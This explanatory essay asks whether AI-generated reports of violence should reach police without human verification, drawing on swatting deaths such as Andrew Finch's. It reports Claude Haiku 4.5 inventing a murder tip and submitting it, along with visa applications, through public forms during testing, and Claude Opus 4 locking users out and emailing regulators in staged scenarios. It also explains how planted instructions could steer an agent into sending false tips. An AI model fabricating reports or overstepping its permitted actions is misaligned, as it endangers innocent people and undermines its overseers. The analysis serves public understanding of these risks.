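# Swatting, false tips and armed police: should AI reports of violence go to police without human verification?

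## How emergency tips and AI reports reach the police

Swatting means making a false emergency report so that armed police go to a person's address. The name comes from the SWAT ("special weapons and tactics") teams that American police forces use for hostage-takings and gunmen. APCO International, an association for people who work in emergency communications, credits the FBI with coining the word in 2008 and says the practice is many years older. The FBI probably did not coin it. Its *Don't Make the Call*, dated 4 February 2008, treats "swatting" as a name already in use, and Popik's *SWATing (Swatting)*, a collection of early printed examples, lists "swatters" in the February 2008 issue of the magazine *CSO*. According to APCO International, most agencies send patrol officers to assess the scene before they ask for a SWAT team, so a swatting call does not always bring one.

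Swatting callers have had various motives. The FBI's 2008 article describes five callers who targeted more than 100 victims in over 60 cities between 2002 and 2006, mostly for bragging rights. FBI (2025) lists harassment, intimidation and retaliation as purposes.

AI has since become another source of reports about violence. An AI report is information about suspected violence that an AI system produced or flagged and that reaches an outside authority. Much of what can go wrong with these reports already goes wrong with ordinary telephone calls, and researchers have had recordings of those calls to study.

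### One call, from the telephone to the doorstep

Americans make at least 240 million calls to 911 a year, and relatively few concern a crime in progress, according to Neusteter, Scaffidi and colleagues at the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organization. A call-taker questions the caller, and a dispatcher then sends officers and tells them by radio what the caller said. At some centers, one person does both jobs.

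Call-takers ask fairly standard questions. *Lesson Plan Chapter 5*, from a training course for call-takers in Arkansas, starts with where and when, because a crime still in progress needs officers immediately, and any mention of a weapon makes the call high priority. The call-taker must then pick an incident type from a fixed list in the dispatch software, and each type carries a priority code. The City of Portland compares this ranking to triage in a hospital emergency room, although a triage nurse, unlike a call-taker, can look at the patient. The City of Tucson acknowledges that the priority first assigned to a call is based on the caller's account and does not always match what police find. APCO International also acknowledges that call-takers have no sure way to tell a hoax from a real emergency.

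Gillooly (2020) followed one call line by line in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*. On 16 July 2009, Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor, came home to Cambridge, Massachusetts, found his front door jammed and pushed it open with his driver's help. A woman outside called 911 and began by saying, "I don't know what's happening." She explained that another woman had pointed out two men trying to get into the house, and that they had to barge in. The caller said she had also seen two suitcases, so the men might live there.

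The call-taker asked the caller whether the men might have been breaking in, and she did not know. When he asked whether they had kicked the door, she answered that they had pushed it. He asked what the suitcases had to do with anything. Then he asked which apartment the men "broke into," though she had never agreed that they broke into one, and she suggested for a second time that they might live there and have had trouble with the key. The call went out as breaking and entering, the most serious of three labels that Gillooly says might have fitted. The other two were a suspicious circumstance and a "citizen assist."

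Over the radio, the dispatcher described a possible break-in in progress, with two suspects who had barged into the home and had suitcases. The dispatcher kept only one hedge, the word "possible," and left out the caller's explanation that the suitcases were a sign the men lived there. Without that explanation, an officer who hears of two suspects with suitcases may well think of stolen goods. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. An officer asked for the caller to come to the front door, apparently believing she was inside. After a heated argument, Crowley arrested Gates. Gillooly studied a single case and grants that nobody can know whether a more cautious message would have changed the outcome.

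Still, there are reasons to expect call-takers to overrate calls. Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, writes that training teaches staff to prefer sending too many officers over sending too few, and that call-takers risk discipline if they underrate a call. Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report* calls the two errors over-triage and under-triage. Older studies that Gillooly cites found that, at some centers, officers downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls after reaching the scene.

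Officers do not always correct the rating, though. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarizes a later study in which Gillooly analyzed more than 20,000 calls to a center in southeast Michigan. Officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if the center had already done so. Part of that gap must reflect calls that really were dangerous. A better test compares the 31 call-takers with one another. Some were "alarmists" who habitually rated calls as high priority, and neither the caller's problem nor the neighborhood predicted whether one of them would pick up. Police were six times more likely to rate a mental health call as high priority if an alarmist had handled it, and twice as likely for an assault call. The study did not test whether this leads officers to use more force.

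An experiment by the criminologist Paul Taylor comes closer to that question. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes how Taylor gave more than 300 serving officers laser guns and played them a recorded dispatch about a possible trespasser. The officers then saw a man on a screen quickly pull a cellphone from his pocket. Of those who heard only the basic description, 28% shot him. The figure was 62% among officers who heard a false update that he appeared to be holding a gun, and 6% among those accurately told that he was talking on a cellphone. Officers may act differently outside a simulator, but Taylor assigned the messages at random, so the differences come from the update.

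It therefore matters when a caller's doubts don't reach the officers. Before a Cleveland officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice in 2014, a caller had warned that the gun was "probably fake," but Gillooly notes that the dispatcher did not pass this on. She suggests adding a box to the dispatch software that call-takers could tick when a caller is unsure. This would not help when a caller lies with confidence. In Wichita in 2017, police killed a man after a hoax call. The officers who arrived believed that someone inside had murdered his father and taken hostages, according to *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas.

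### Three routes for an AI report

An AI agent, meaning a model with access to tools such as email or a web browser, can contact police itself, even through a web form. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which agents reported wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases from testing and internal use, including Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. Unless the agent's operator requires it to ask permission, nobody checks the claim before it arrives, so any checking is left to the recipient. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026 was marked as spam and got no further than the site's records,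 where police found it only after Anthropic had told them about it.

A company that runs a chatbot can also report what its users write to police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the maker of ChatGPT does this. Automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible threat"), scan conversations. Trained staff read what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. They dismiss the case, act against the account, or escalate it to a smaller group of investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies police. A referral is the decision to pass a user's messages or identity to police, and the referral threshold is how credible and imminent a threat must look before a company makes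 one. OpenAI says it keeps its threshold flexible because a person planning violence may never type out the target, the means and the time.

So people check the flagged conversations on this route, possibly twice. A reviewer can judge whether a message reads like a plan or a short story, but the chat will not usually show whether the user owns a gun. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for how many flags reviewers dismiss or how many referrals turn out to be mistaken.

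Reports from cameras and other sensors pass through more people. The Baltimore Banner traced the chain in Baltimore County, Maryland, where Omnilert software searches images from 7,000 school cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff look at a suspicious image first. If they think it shows a gun, the alert goes to the school district's security office and the principal. The principal can then alert the school resource officer, who can call the county police. This allows several checks, but they work only if the people involved tell one another what they find. At Kenwood High School, the security office canceled an alert triggered by a bag of chips, but the principal did not know it had been canceled, and police pointed guns at a student.

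Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told the Banner that principals "are not security experts." He often settles an alert by sending the principal a picture and asking who the child is. He also said his district had had no false positives, but one example he gave of what the alerts turn up was children with toy weapons, which are false positives by the usual definition.

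### False positives, base rates and human verification

A false positive is an alert or report about someone who poses no threat. The number a system produces depends on its accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of screened people or conversations that involve a real threat. When the base rate is very low, most of the alerts from even an accurate system are false positives.

Suppose a classifier screens a million conversations, ten of which contain a real threat. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Without human review, police would get nine real threats and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be real. If reviewers kept all nine real threats and threw out 99% of the false ones, police would get nine real reports and about ten false ones. Even with reviewers this accurate, a referral would be slightly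 more likely to concern a harmless person than a dangerous one. These numbers are invented, and real systems may do better or worse.

Human verification means that a person checks whether an AI report is true and serious before anyone contacts police. A reviewer can reread the conversation and see that a threat is serious in tone, but usually needs corroboration to learn whether it is true. Corroboration is independent evidence, such as an officer's own observation or a second caller. Three reviewers who look at the same blurry image are still relying on one source. A report remains an unverified tip until a second source confirms it, even if a person has approved it.

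The police response to the tip matters as much as whether the tip is true. Officers may make a welfare check, which is a visit to see whether someone is safe, or an armed response, in which they arrive with weapons drawn or ready because they expect violence.

### Malice, mistake and manipulation

People who compare AI reports with swatting sometimes confuse three kinds of false report. In a malicious report, the person reporting knows the story is false and wants police to act on it, as the Wichita caller did. A sincere but mistaken report comes from someone who misreads what they see, and most errors by cameras and chat reviewers are of this kind. In a manipulated report, someone tricks an AI system into making a report its operator did not want.

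AI models read instructions and ordinary text in the same way, so a stranger can manipulate a model by hiding a command in a document it has to process. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) uses planted instructions of this sort, such as one to report an inflated stock count. The paper concerns what assistants tell their own users and does not test reports to police. But if an agent can be manipulated into reporting a false stock count and also has access to email, it could in principle be manipulated into swatting someone by sending police a false tip. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*, reports that the model made up a witness's story during automated testing, so no person set out to deceive the police and no witness misread a scene.

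Whether a false report is a hoax, a mistake or the result of manipulation makes little difference to the person who opens the door, because officers act on what they have heard. But the cause matters a great deal for prevention. The Wichita caller got 20 years in prison, which may deter other hoaxers but cannot stop an honest reviewer from misjudging a chat. Reducing mistakes requires better checks and more careful wording, while manipulation requires limits on what an AI agent can send without permission.

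People disagree about who should receive AI reports of violence and what checks should come first. Some think a person must check every report before police see it, since a false one can bring armed officers to the home of somebody harmless. Others want threats to reach police sooner, because a company that waits until a threat looks imminent may wait too long. There is also a case for first telling someone other than the police, such as a parent, a trusted contact or a crisis worker, who can find out what is going on without involving armed officers.

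## People killed or hurt after false emergency reports

### Wichita, 28 December 2017

Andrew Finch, who was 28, lived with his mother and several relatives and lodgers at 1033 West McCormick Street in Wichita, Kansas. A police officer killed him after a quarrel between strangers led to a false emergency call that sent police to the house. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, said in *Ohio Gamer Pleads Guilty In Swatting that Caused a Death* that this was believed to be the first death in the country during a swatting incident. It is also the best documented. The Sedgwick County District Attorney (2018), Marc Bennett, had recordings of the calls and radio traffic, body-camera video and interviews with the officers, and he published a timeline precise almost to the second.

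Casey Viner, in Ohio, and Shane Gaskill, in Wichita, fell out over a $1.50 bet in the video game Call of Duty, according to the Associated Press' *Man sentenced in 'swatting' case that led to Kan. man's death* (2022). Viner asked Tyler Barriss, a Los Angeles man who had made dozens of hoax calls, to swat Gaskill. Gaskill noticed that Barriss was following him online, dared him to do it and claimed to live at 1033 West McCormick. He had once lived there but had moved out, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas. Chief Judge Tymkovich writes in *Finch v. Rapp* (2022), the ruling in a later lawsuit, that none of the players lived in Wichita, but the prosecutors who charged Gaskill are more likely to be right. Finch did not know any of the three men.

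At 6:10 p.m. Barriss reached the employee who answers the phone at Wichita's city building after hours. He said that his mother had struck his father with a gun, and the employee tried to transfer him to 911. The connection failed, or Barriss hung up, and he called back twice. At 6:18 he reached a 911 call-taker and told a different story. He said he had shot his father in the head during an argument, that his father was not breathing, and that he was pointing a gun at his mother and little brother in a closet. He added that he was thinking of setting the house on fire and killing himself. The call lasted less than four minutes, and the call-taker spent much of it asking him to repeat things because the line kept cutting out.

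Officers heard the alert at 6:19, while Barriss was still talking. The dispatcher announced a shooting and said about twenty seconds later that it was self-inflicted. He then read the entry properly and corrected himself, telling officers that the victim was the caller's father and that the caller now had a gun on two other relatives, his mother and brother. The threat to burn the house went into the dispatch software at 6:23. Tymkovich writes that the dispatcher reported it to officers. Bennett found that it never went out by radio, although officers could have read it on the screens in their cars. Some officers later remembered hearing about a sister in the closet instead of a brother, and one deputy recalled that it sounded like an "execution."

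These errors in relaying the call made little difference, because the officers still received the central lie. Before the arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a caller expressed doubts that never reached the police. Barriss expressed none, so armed officers would have gone to the same house even if his call had been relayed perfectly.

Some details could have raised suspicion. Barriss gave different accounts of who had used the gun, calling himself Brian to the city employee and Ryan to the call-taker. One officer told investigators that on the way, the story "didn't add up to me", since a man who had shot his father by accident had no obvious reason to hold the rest of the family at gunpoint. The sergeant in command, Benjamin Jonker, asked the dispatcher whether police had any history with the address or the phone number, and learned only of a medical call that August about a stroke. At 6:26 he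 asked whether anyone had tried to call the man back. The dispatcher answered that he had no number.

The city employee got a number from the caller, but Bennett's report is inconsistent about when 911 received it. The time is 6:17 in the report's timeline, but the employee put the exchange at 6:35, after the shooting, which fits better with what the dispatcher told Jonker.

The clearest mismatch between Barriss's account and the scene was that he described Finch's two-story house as having one story, but he did so in a second conversation with 911 that began twelve minutes after the shot. Before the shot, what officers saw seemed to support his account. Through an upstairs window they saw a figure bending rhythmically at the waist, and one officer said it looked like someone giving CPR. Justin Rapp, the officer who later fired, agreed. An officer's own observation is supposed to corroborate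 a report, but these officers were looking at an ambiguous shadow after hearing that a man inside had stopped breathing.

By 6:28 police had the house surrounded in the dark. Five officers and deputies stood at the corner of the house next door, about 47 feet east of Finch's front door, one with a rifle and another with a shield. Others were to the west. Jonker had crossed the street to the north and taken Rapp, who had a rifle, to cover the front from a distance. Rapp stood behind a car about 122 feet from the door. Jonker was getting ready to call the suspect out over a loudspeaker.

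Finch opened the door before he could. His mother told investigators that she had seen red and blue lights in her window and got up to see what was happening. Finch stepped onto the porch, and officers on two sides began shouting at him to show his hands, step off the porch and walk toward them. According to Tymkovich, none of them announced that they were police. Finch raised his hands to about the level of his ears and then lowered them. About ten seconds after the door opened, Rapp fired once. The bullet broke up on the edge of the storm door, and the fragments hit Finch, who was unarmed, in the chest.

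Rapp said he had seen Finch lift the side of his clothing as though drawing a gun, and that he then believed he saw a gun coming up toward the officers to the east. Those officers were less than half as far from Finch as Rapp was. A deputy among them said he held his fire because he had seen no gun and thought Finch might be reaching for the door handle. The officer who had ridden with Rapp and stood near him thought Finch was struggling with the doorknob to get back inside. Other officers thought he was going for a weapon, but some did not fire because they feared hitting colleagues on the far side of the porch. The Lawrence Journal-World counts a dozen officers who did not shoot.

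The hoax explains why so many guns were pointed at Finch's porch, and it must have made an innocent movement look worse. It does not fully explain the shot, because officers with a closer view had heard roughly the same false story and interpreted the movement differently.

Police still believed Barriss while Finch was dying. They ordered Finch's mother and the other residents out of the house and handcuffed them. At 6:40 Barriss was on the phone with 911 again, describing a black handgun and gasoline poured around the house. The dispatcher passed this on to the officers searching the rooms, and Jonker replied that he could not smell any gasoline. Doctors pronounced Finch dead at 7:03.

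### Prosecutions, immunity and a settlement

Barriss pleaded guilty to 51 federal counts for Finch's death and hoaxes elsewhere, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in March 2019. "Whether or not I pulled the trigger, I take full responsibility," he said in court, according to KMUW's *Man Behind Fatal 'Swatting' Call Gets 20-Year Prison Sentence*. Viner, who had tried to erase his messages to the other two, got 15 months and had to pay $2,500 in restitution, according to *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2019). Prosecutors agreed to put off Gaskill's case but revived it after he broke the terms, and in September 2022 he got 18 months for wire fraud.

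Rapp faced neither charges nor discipline. Bennett wrote that the shooting "should not have happened," but Kansas law gives immunity from prosecution to anyone who reasonably believes that deadly force is necessary to protect another person. Bennett concluded that he did not have enough evidence that Rapp's belief was unreasonable at that moment, given what the dispatcher had told him. The police department's internal investigation then exonerated Rapp. He later became a detective, according to Insurance Journal's *Wichita, Kansas Settles Fatal SWAT Shooting Suit for $5M*.

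Finch's family sued Rapp, Jonker and the city. Rapp invoked qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In July 2022 the federal appeals court denied him that protection. At that stage the judges had to accept the trial court's view of what a jury could reasonably find, which was that Rapp could see Finch's hands were empty and that the gun-drawing motion never happened. On those facts, Tymkovich wrote, earlier cases had made it clear enough that officers may not shoot an unarmed, unthreatening person, even when they are responding to a report of something dangerous.

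Bennett and the appeals court did not contradict each other, because he had to ask whether he could prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, while the judges asked whether a jury should hear the family's version of events. Neither decided what Rapp saw. But the ruling means a false report is not a complete defense for the officer who acts on it.

The family's claim against the city failed. They argued that weak discipline and a custom of shooting harmless people had led to Finch's death, but the court found no evidence of a pattern connected to it. The city council still voted 6 to 1 in March 2023 for a $5 million settlement, according to Kansas Public Radio's *City of Wichita agrees to $5 million settlement in Andrew Finch shooting*. The city paid $3.5 million and an insurer covered the rest. The money went to Finch's two children. Because the case settled, no jury ruled on the shooting.

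### Other swatting cases

Mark Herring held the Twitter username @Tennessee, which a group including Shane Sonderman wanted to take from him and sell. Such names can fetch thousands of dollars. The group harassed owners until they gave in, using threatening texts, unordered food deliveries and swatting. On 27 April 2020, a member told emergency services that he had shot a woman in the head at Herring's home in Sumner County, Tennessee. Officers found Herring on his porch, pointed guns at him and ordered him to approach with his hands up. No one fired, but he had a fatal heart attack before anyone there knew the call was a hoax, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Tennessee's *Serial Swatter Sentenced to Sixty Months in Federal Custody*.

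Herring's family told reporters that he came outside with a gun because he had heard someone was on his property. According to their account in Law & Crime, he threw the gun away to show he was no threat, then raised his hands. His daughter believes fear caused the heart attack. Nobody can be certain of that in a single case, but the timing makes it hard to doubt. The officers seem to have shown more restraint than those in Wichita, even though Herring did have a gun. Training officers to hold their fire would not prevent a death like his.

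On 18 February 2015, a caller to a Maryland terrorism hotline pretended to be Tyran Dobbs and said he had a loaded gun, plastic explosives and three hostages. He threatened to start killing the hostages in 15 minutes unless someone brought him $15,000. More than 40 officers went to Dobbs's home and stayed for over two and a half hours. A tactical team shot him in the chest and face with rubber bullets. He suffered bruised lungs, a broken rib and numerous broken bones on the left side of his face, and needed about three operations to reconstruct his face (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Catonsville Man Sentenced To 2 Years In Prison For “Swatting” Incident*). Zachary Lee, an acquaintance who had asked for the call, was sentenced to two years in prison. The caller, Robert Walker-McDaid, lived in Coventry, England, and had never met Dobbs. Dolan (2024) reports that a British court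 spared him jail more than nine years after the call.

A month before the Dobbs call, a hoax in Oklahoma nearly got a police officer killed. At about 4 a.m. on 15 January 2015, a man who gave his name as Dallas Horton told 911 that he had put a bomb in a preschool in the town of Sentinel. At about 6 a.m. the police chief, Louis Ross, and several sheriff's deputies forced their way into Horton's house, and Horton shot Ross several times. Ross lived because someone from the sheriff's office had lent him a bulletproof vest just before they went in. The Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation's first statement, *OSBI Helps Investigate Shooting of Sentinel Police Chief*, still described the man in the house as the caller.

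Police soon learned that Horton's phones had not made the calls. Another man, James Holly, confessed that he had used Horton's name because he was angry with him, according to News 9's *Affidavit* (2015). CBS News' *Man unlikely to face charges after allegedly shooting police chief* reported that Horton would probably not face charges for shooting Ross. In Sentinel, unlike in Wichita, about two hours passed between the call and the raid. Police had some time to ask whether the man who gave Horton's name was Horton, but they went ahead with the raid on the assumption that he was.

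A Tucson case from 2026 is still in dispute. On 10 April someone who gave the name of Axeel Melendez, 24, called a non-emergency city line and said that his father had shot his sister. Pima County sheriff's deputies entered Melendez's home and shot him, and he is now paralyzed from the chest down. His lawyer, Dev Sethi, says that the caller was an impostor who mispronounced Melendez's first name, and that less than 48 hours earlier a hacker had sent Melendez a threat and demanded a ransom for his accounts, as Medoza (2026) reports in *A Tucson man seeks $176 million from Pima County Sheriff’s Department*. The family's claim alleges that officials ignored warnings that hackers were threatening to swat him, according to Cree (2026), in *Paralyzed man seeks $176M for deputies’ fatal shooting*. (The headline is wrong about "fatal.")

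Police1's *BWC* (2026), published a month before the claim, says instead that Melendez made the call himself, waited for the deputies with a gun and pointed it at them. His having a gun fits both accounts, since a man whom strangers have just threatened might well pick one up when people enter his house, as Herring did when he heard someone outside. The gun therefore doesn't show who made the call. Phone records may settle that question, but until they do, Melendez is a probable but unproven victim of swatting.

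Swatting can harm people without physically injuring them. In October 2026, a couple in Baytown, Texas, shared video of armed officers trying to kick in their door after the second false report about their home that year. One resident came out and got on the ground. *Baytown couple traumatized from second swatting incident this year* (Wallace, 2026) describes how the incident affected the couple. The second visit is troubling because there had already been a false report about the address.

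In December 2024, someone emailed a bomb threat against the Georgia home of Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress. A bomb-squad officer on the way to the home collided with a car driven by Tammie Pickelsimer, who died. She did not live at the address and no officer pointed a gun at her, so a count of people killed by an armed response would exclude her, even though she would be alive if nobody had sent the threat.

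### Killings that began with a sincere report

Most false reports from AI systems will be mistakes, whereas Barriss's call was a deliberate hoax. A closer comparison is three cases in which police killed someone after an ordinary person called 911.

On 5 August 2014 Ronald Ritchie, a shopper at a Walmart in Beavercreek, Ohio, told 911 that a man was walking around the store with a gun and pointing it at people. Officers went in expecting a gunman threatening customers. The man was John Crawford III, 22, who had picked up an air rifle the store sold and was carrying it while talking on his phone. An officer shot Crawford almost as soon as he saw him. Another shopper, Angela Williams, collapsed and died as she fled. Ritchie later told the *Guardian* that Crawford had never shouldered the rifle and aimed it at anyone, but still said Crawford had been waving it about.

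The report was partly true. Crawford did have something that looked like a rifle, but the report was wrong about what he was doing with it. It is debatable whether Ritchie was entirely sincere. A local judge later found probable cause to charge him with making a false alarm, but prosecutors did not pursue the charge. A grand jury declined to indict the officer.

The caller in the Tamir Rice case, in Cleveland that November, was much more accurate. He told 911 that someone outside a recreation center kept pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people, but that the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. Rice was in fact a child with a pellet gun. The call-taker left both remarks out of the typed entry, so the dispatcher could pass on only the report of someone pointing a gun at people. Officers drove up close to Rice, and one shot him within about two seconds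 of arriving. A grand jury brought no charges. The city paid Rice's family $6 million and suspended the call-taker for eight days.

The 911 caller who reported Tamir Rice didn't lie and even said the gun was probably fake, but the officers weren't told. A company that refers a chat to police could make the same mistake if a reviewer noted "possibly fiction" and the summary sent to police left it out. Taylor's simulator experiment suggests that such an omission can affect whether officers fire.

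Police killed Robert Dotson, 52, because they went to the wrong house, not because of a problem with the report. Late on 5 April 2023, officers in Farmington, New Mexico, answered a domestic violence call from 5308 Valley View Avenue but went to 5305, across the street. They knocked and announced themselves. When nobody came, they asked the dispatcher to phone the caller and have them come to the door. The officers were preparing to leave when Dotson opened his door holding a handgun, and they shot him. His wife then fired at the people outside, not knowing they were police, and the officers shot back but missed her.

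The dispatcher had the right address, but the information was still wrong by the time it mattered. Finch also died at an address that did not belong to the person the caller had in mind. A reviewer at a chatbot company can likewise be right that a user is dangerous and still send officers to the wrong home if the user has left the address on the account, and rereading the conversation would not catch that error.

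Like Herring and the householder in Sentinel, Dotson had a gun. Gun ownership is common enough in the United States that police who go to an innocent person's home at night will sometimes find that person armed. Someone who has done nothing wrong has no reason to expect police, and may be more likely to mistake them for intruders.

### How many swatting calls there are, and how many end in death

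Nobody knows how many swatting calls Americans make. A&E reports that, according to the FBI, no national statistics track them, and instead cites an FBI agent's 2013 estimate of hundreds a year. Kevin Kolbe, a former FBI agent, later put the number at about 400 in 2011 and more than 1,000 in 2019. Both estimates are the impressions of people with relevant experience, and neither comes with a method that others could repeat. In 2023 the FBI opened a national database where police forces can log incidents, but participation is voluntary, so a rise in the total might only mean that more forces had joined.

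The estimates may be too low, judging by the case of Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. He admitted to making more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. His targets included schools, places of worship, government officials and private homes. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in February 2025. He averaged about 260 calls a year, a large share of the "hundreds" estimated for the whole country. A few prolific callers can evidently change the national total, so it may vary widely from year to year depending on who is active.

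Groups also make false reports. A member of one, Purgatory, pleaded guilty in a Department of Justice case over hoaxes against a school, an airport in Albany, New York, and a home in Alabama. In late August 2025, as the autumn term began, callers falsely reported gunmen at a dozen or more American universities, including Villanova, the University of South Carolina and the University of Arkansas. Students barricaded themselves in rooms while armed officers searched the buildings. Someone who claimed to lead Purgatory told *WIRED* that the group was responsible, though people who make hoax calls for attention are unreliable sources about what they have done.

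Most swatting calls seem to end without physical injury. In August 2026 a caller told police in Canton, South Dakota, that he had just murdered his family and was still armed, which is close to what Barriss said. An officer arrived in under two minutes, and police quickly worked out that the story was false (Ryan, 2026, *Canton Police Received a Swatting Call Monday*). Barriss had made dozens of hoax calls in which nobody was hurt, and his lawyer told the court that after so many he had probably stopped thinking about the harm.

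Estimating a rough death rate requires guessing the number of calls. If there were between 300 and 1,000 a year from 2015 through 2024, the total would be 3,000 to 10,000. Finch and Herring are the two clear deaths in that period, which gives one death for every 1,500 to 5,000 calls. Including Pickelsimer makes it one for every 1,000 to 3,300.

Both numbers in that division could be badly wrong. The number of deaths may be too low, because a fatal heart attack an hour after the police leave might never be reported to a prosecutor, and because police do not always find out that a call was a hoax. The number of calls is probably also too low, given how many one teenager made, and a higher number would reduce the estimated deaths per call.

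The records of individual callers are of limited use for estimating how often false reports lead to a death. Barriss pleaded guilty to 51 counts and one person died, but one in 51 is not a reliable death rate, because investigators looked so hard at his calls only after someone had died. Prosecutors attributed no deaths to Filion. If each of his calls had carried a 1-in-125 chance of killing someone, the chance of his making 375 calls without a death would have been only about 5%. The true rate for calls like his is therefore probably lower than 1 in 125, but his record doesn't show how much lower.

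An average also lumps together different kinds of call. Many of the hoaxes that Barriss and Filion admitted to were threats against schools and other public buildings, where police search a large space and no single resident has to come out and face armed officers. Finch, Herring and Dobbs were all at home when officers arrived expecting a killer or a hostage-taker. Calls that send police to a home expecting violence are presumably much more dangerous than average, and nobody has published a count of them.

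## The view that a person must check every AI report before police see it

Police killed Andrew Finch in Wichita before anyone had tested the story that sent them to his house. If an AI system had told them the same story, they would have surrounded the same house with the same guns. People who want a human check on every AI report start from there, and at its strongest their argument runs as follows:

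1. An AI system often cannot check whether what it has read or heard is true.
2. Police may act on a report of violence within minutes, before they have checked it themselves.
3. An armed response can kill someone who has done nothing.
4. A person who looks at the report before it goes out can often find the error.
5. The delay costs fewer lives than the errors that the check catches.

So no AI report of violence should reach police until a person has checked it.

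Proponents often leave the fifth premise unstated, but their conclusion depends on it. A check that took a week would catch many errors but wouldn't help someone a gunman planned to attack tomorrow. Proponents must also justify checking every report, because a critic could accept all five premises and still want to let the most reliable reports through unchecked. The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to identify those reports in advance, since a model can write a false report as fluently as a true one.

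### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, came up with tasks a user might want done on randomly selected webpages and then did them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask the public for help with old killings.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted the site's tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the wording. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, at around the right time. It had invented the sighting. The tip also asked police to get in touch if this was relevant, but *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model left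 no name or contact details.

Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. But Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." The model may have left the name blank because of the ban on giving out personal data. The ban on destructive submissions could only have helped if the model had recognized that a made-up murder tip is destructive. An instruction to get a person's approval before submitting any form would have worked whether or not the model recognized this.

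The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the police unit that would have vetted it. ABC News notes that officials did not explain the spam flag. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, told police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable. It also objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" who knew about a homicide.

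The delay was in fact 81 days. For the last nine, Anthropic knew about the tip and had not told the police, which is hard to excuse. But the first 72 days matter more here, because nobody at the company had noticed that its model had written to a police department. A detective who took the tip seriously during that time would have had no warning that it was false.

Anthropic then shut down the testing process and added what police described as a new validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Fortune adds that the company is changing its training. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report on the forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company thinks clearer task instructions might have prevented some of the incidents it disclosed, but notes that people give models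 ambiguous tasks every day. It therefore relies on several layers of defense, including training and classifiers.

The White House reacted on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, though the murder tip was probably not its main concern. Anthropic had also told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, in a statement printed in full by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this "not optional" but set out no penalties. At its first official meeting a week later, it discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026)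 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to report incidents.

These are all things a company must do after something has gone wrong, and disclosure at that point would not have helped Finch. Nothing in the White House statement requires a person to approve a message before a model sends it to police.

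The Philadelphia case strongly supports the premise that a person can often find the error. Anyone who had seen the tip and known that a computer program wrote it would have stopped it, because a program could not have been walking past a murder scene. The case also suggests that the first premise is too narrow. The model made up what it reported, although nobody had misled it and there was no source for it to check.

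The case provides almost no evidence about speed or armed officers. The tip concerned an old killing and did not name a suspect or give an address, so police had no reason to send anyone out. If a detective had believed it, the likely harm would have been wasted hours, false hope for a grieving family and perhaps more suspicion of a man who fitted the description. The spam flag is little reassurance, because a tip with a plausible name and telephone number might have got through.

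### Claude Opus 4 and evidence that was not real

A year earlier, Anthropic had described a different problem, in which a model treated what it read as true and acted on it. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's testing and risks, reports tests in made-up workplaces where users were doing something seriously wrong. Testers gave the model tools such as a command line and email, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. Under those conditions, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, it worked for a drug company, found what looked like fraud in a clinical trial and emailed the Food and Drug Administration.

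Anthropic wrote that this kind of reporting might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage the model to act so boldly.

The test was itself an example of the misfire, because the model sent the email even though neither the drug company nor the fraud existed. It could not visit the laboratory or call a patient to check. This is better evidence for the first premise than the Philadelphia tip, although the conditions were unusual and Opus 4 is now an old model. The scenario also involved a regulator rather than the police, and a regulator would normally begin by asking for documents.

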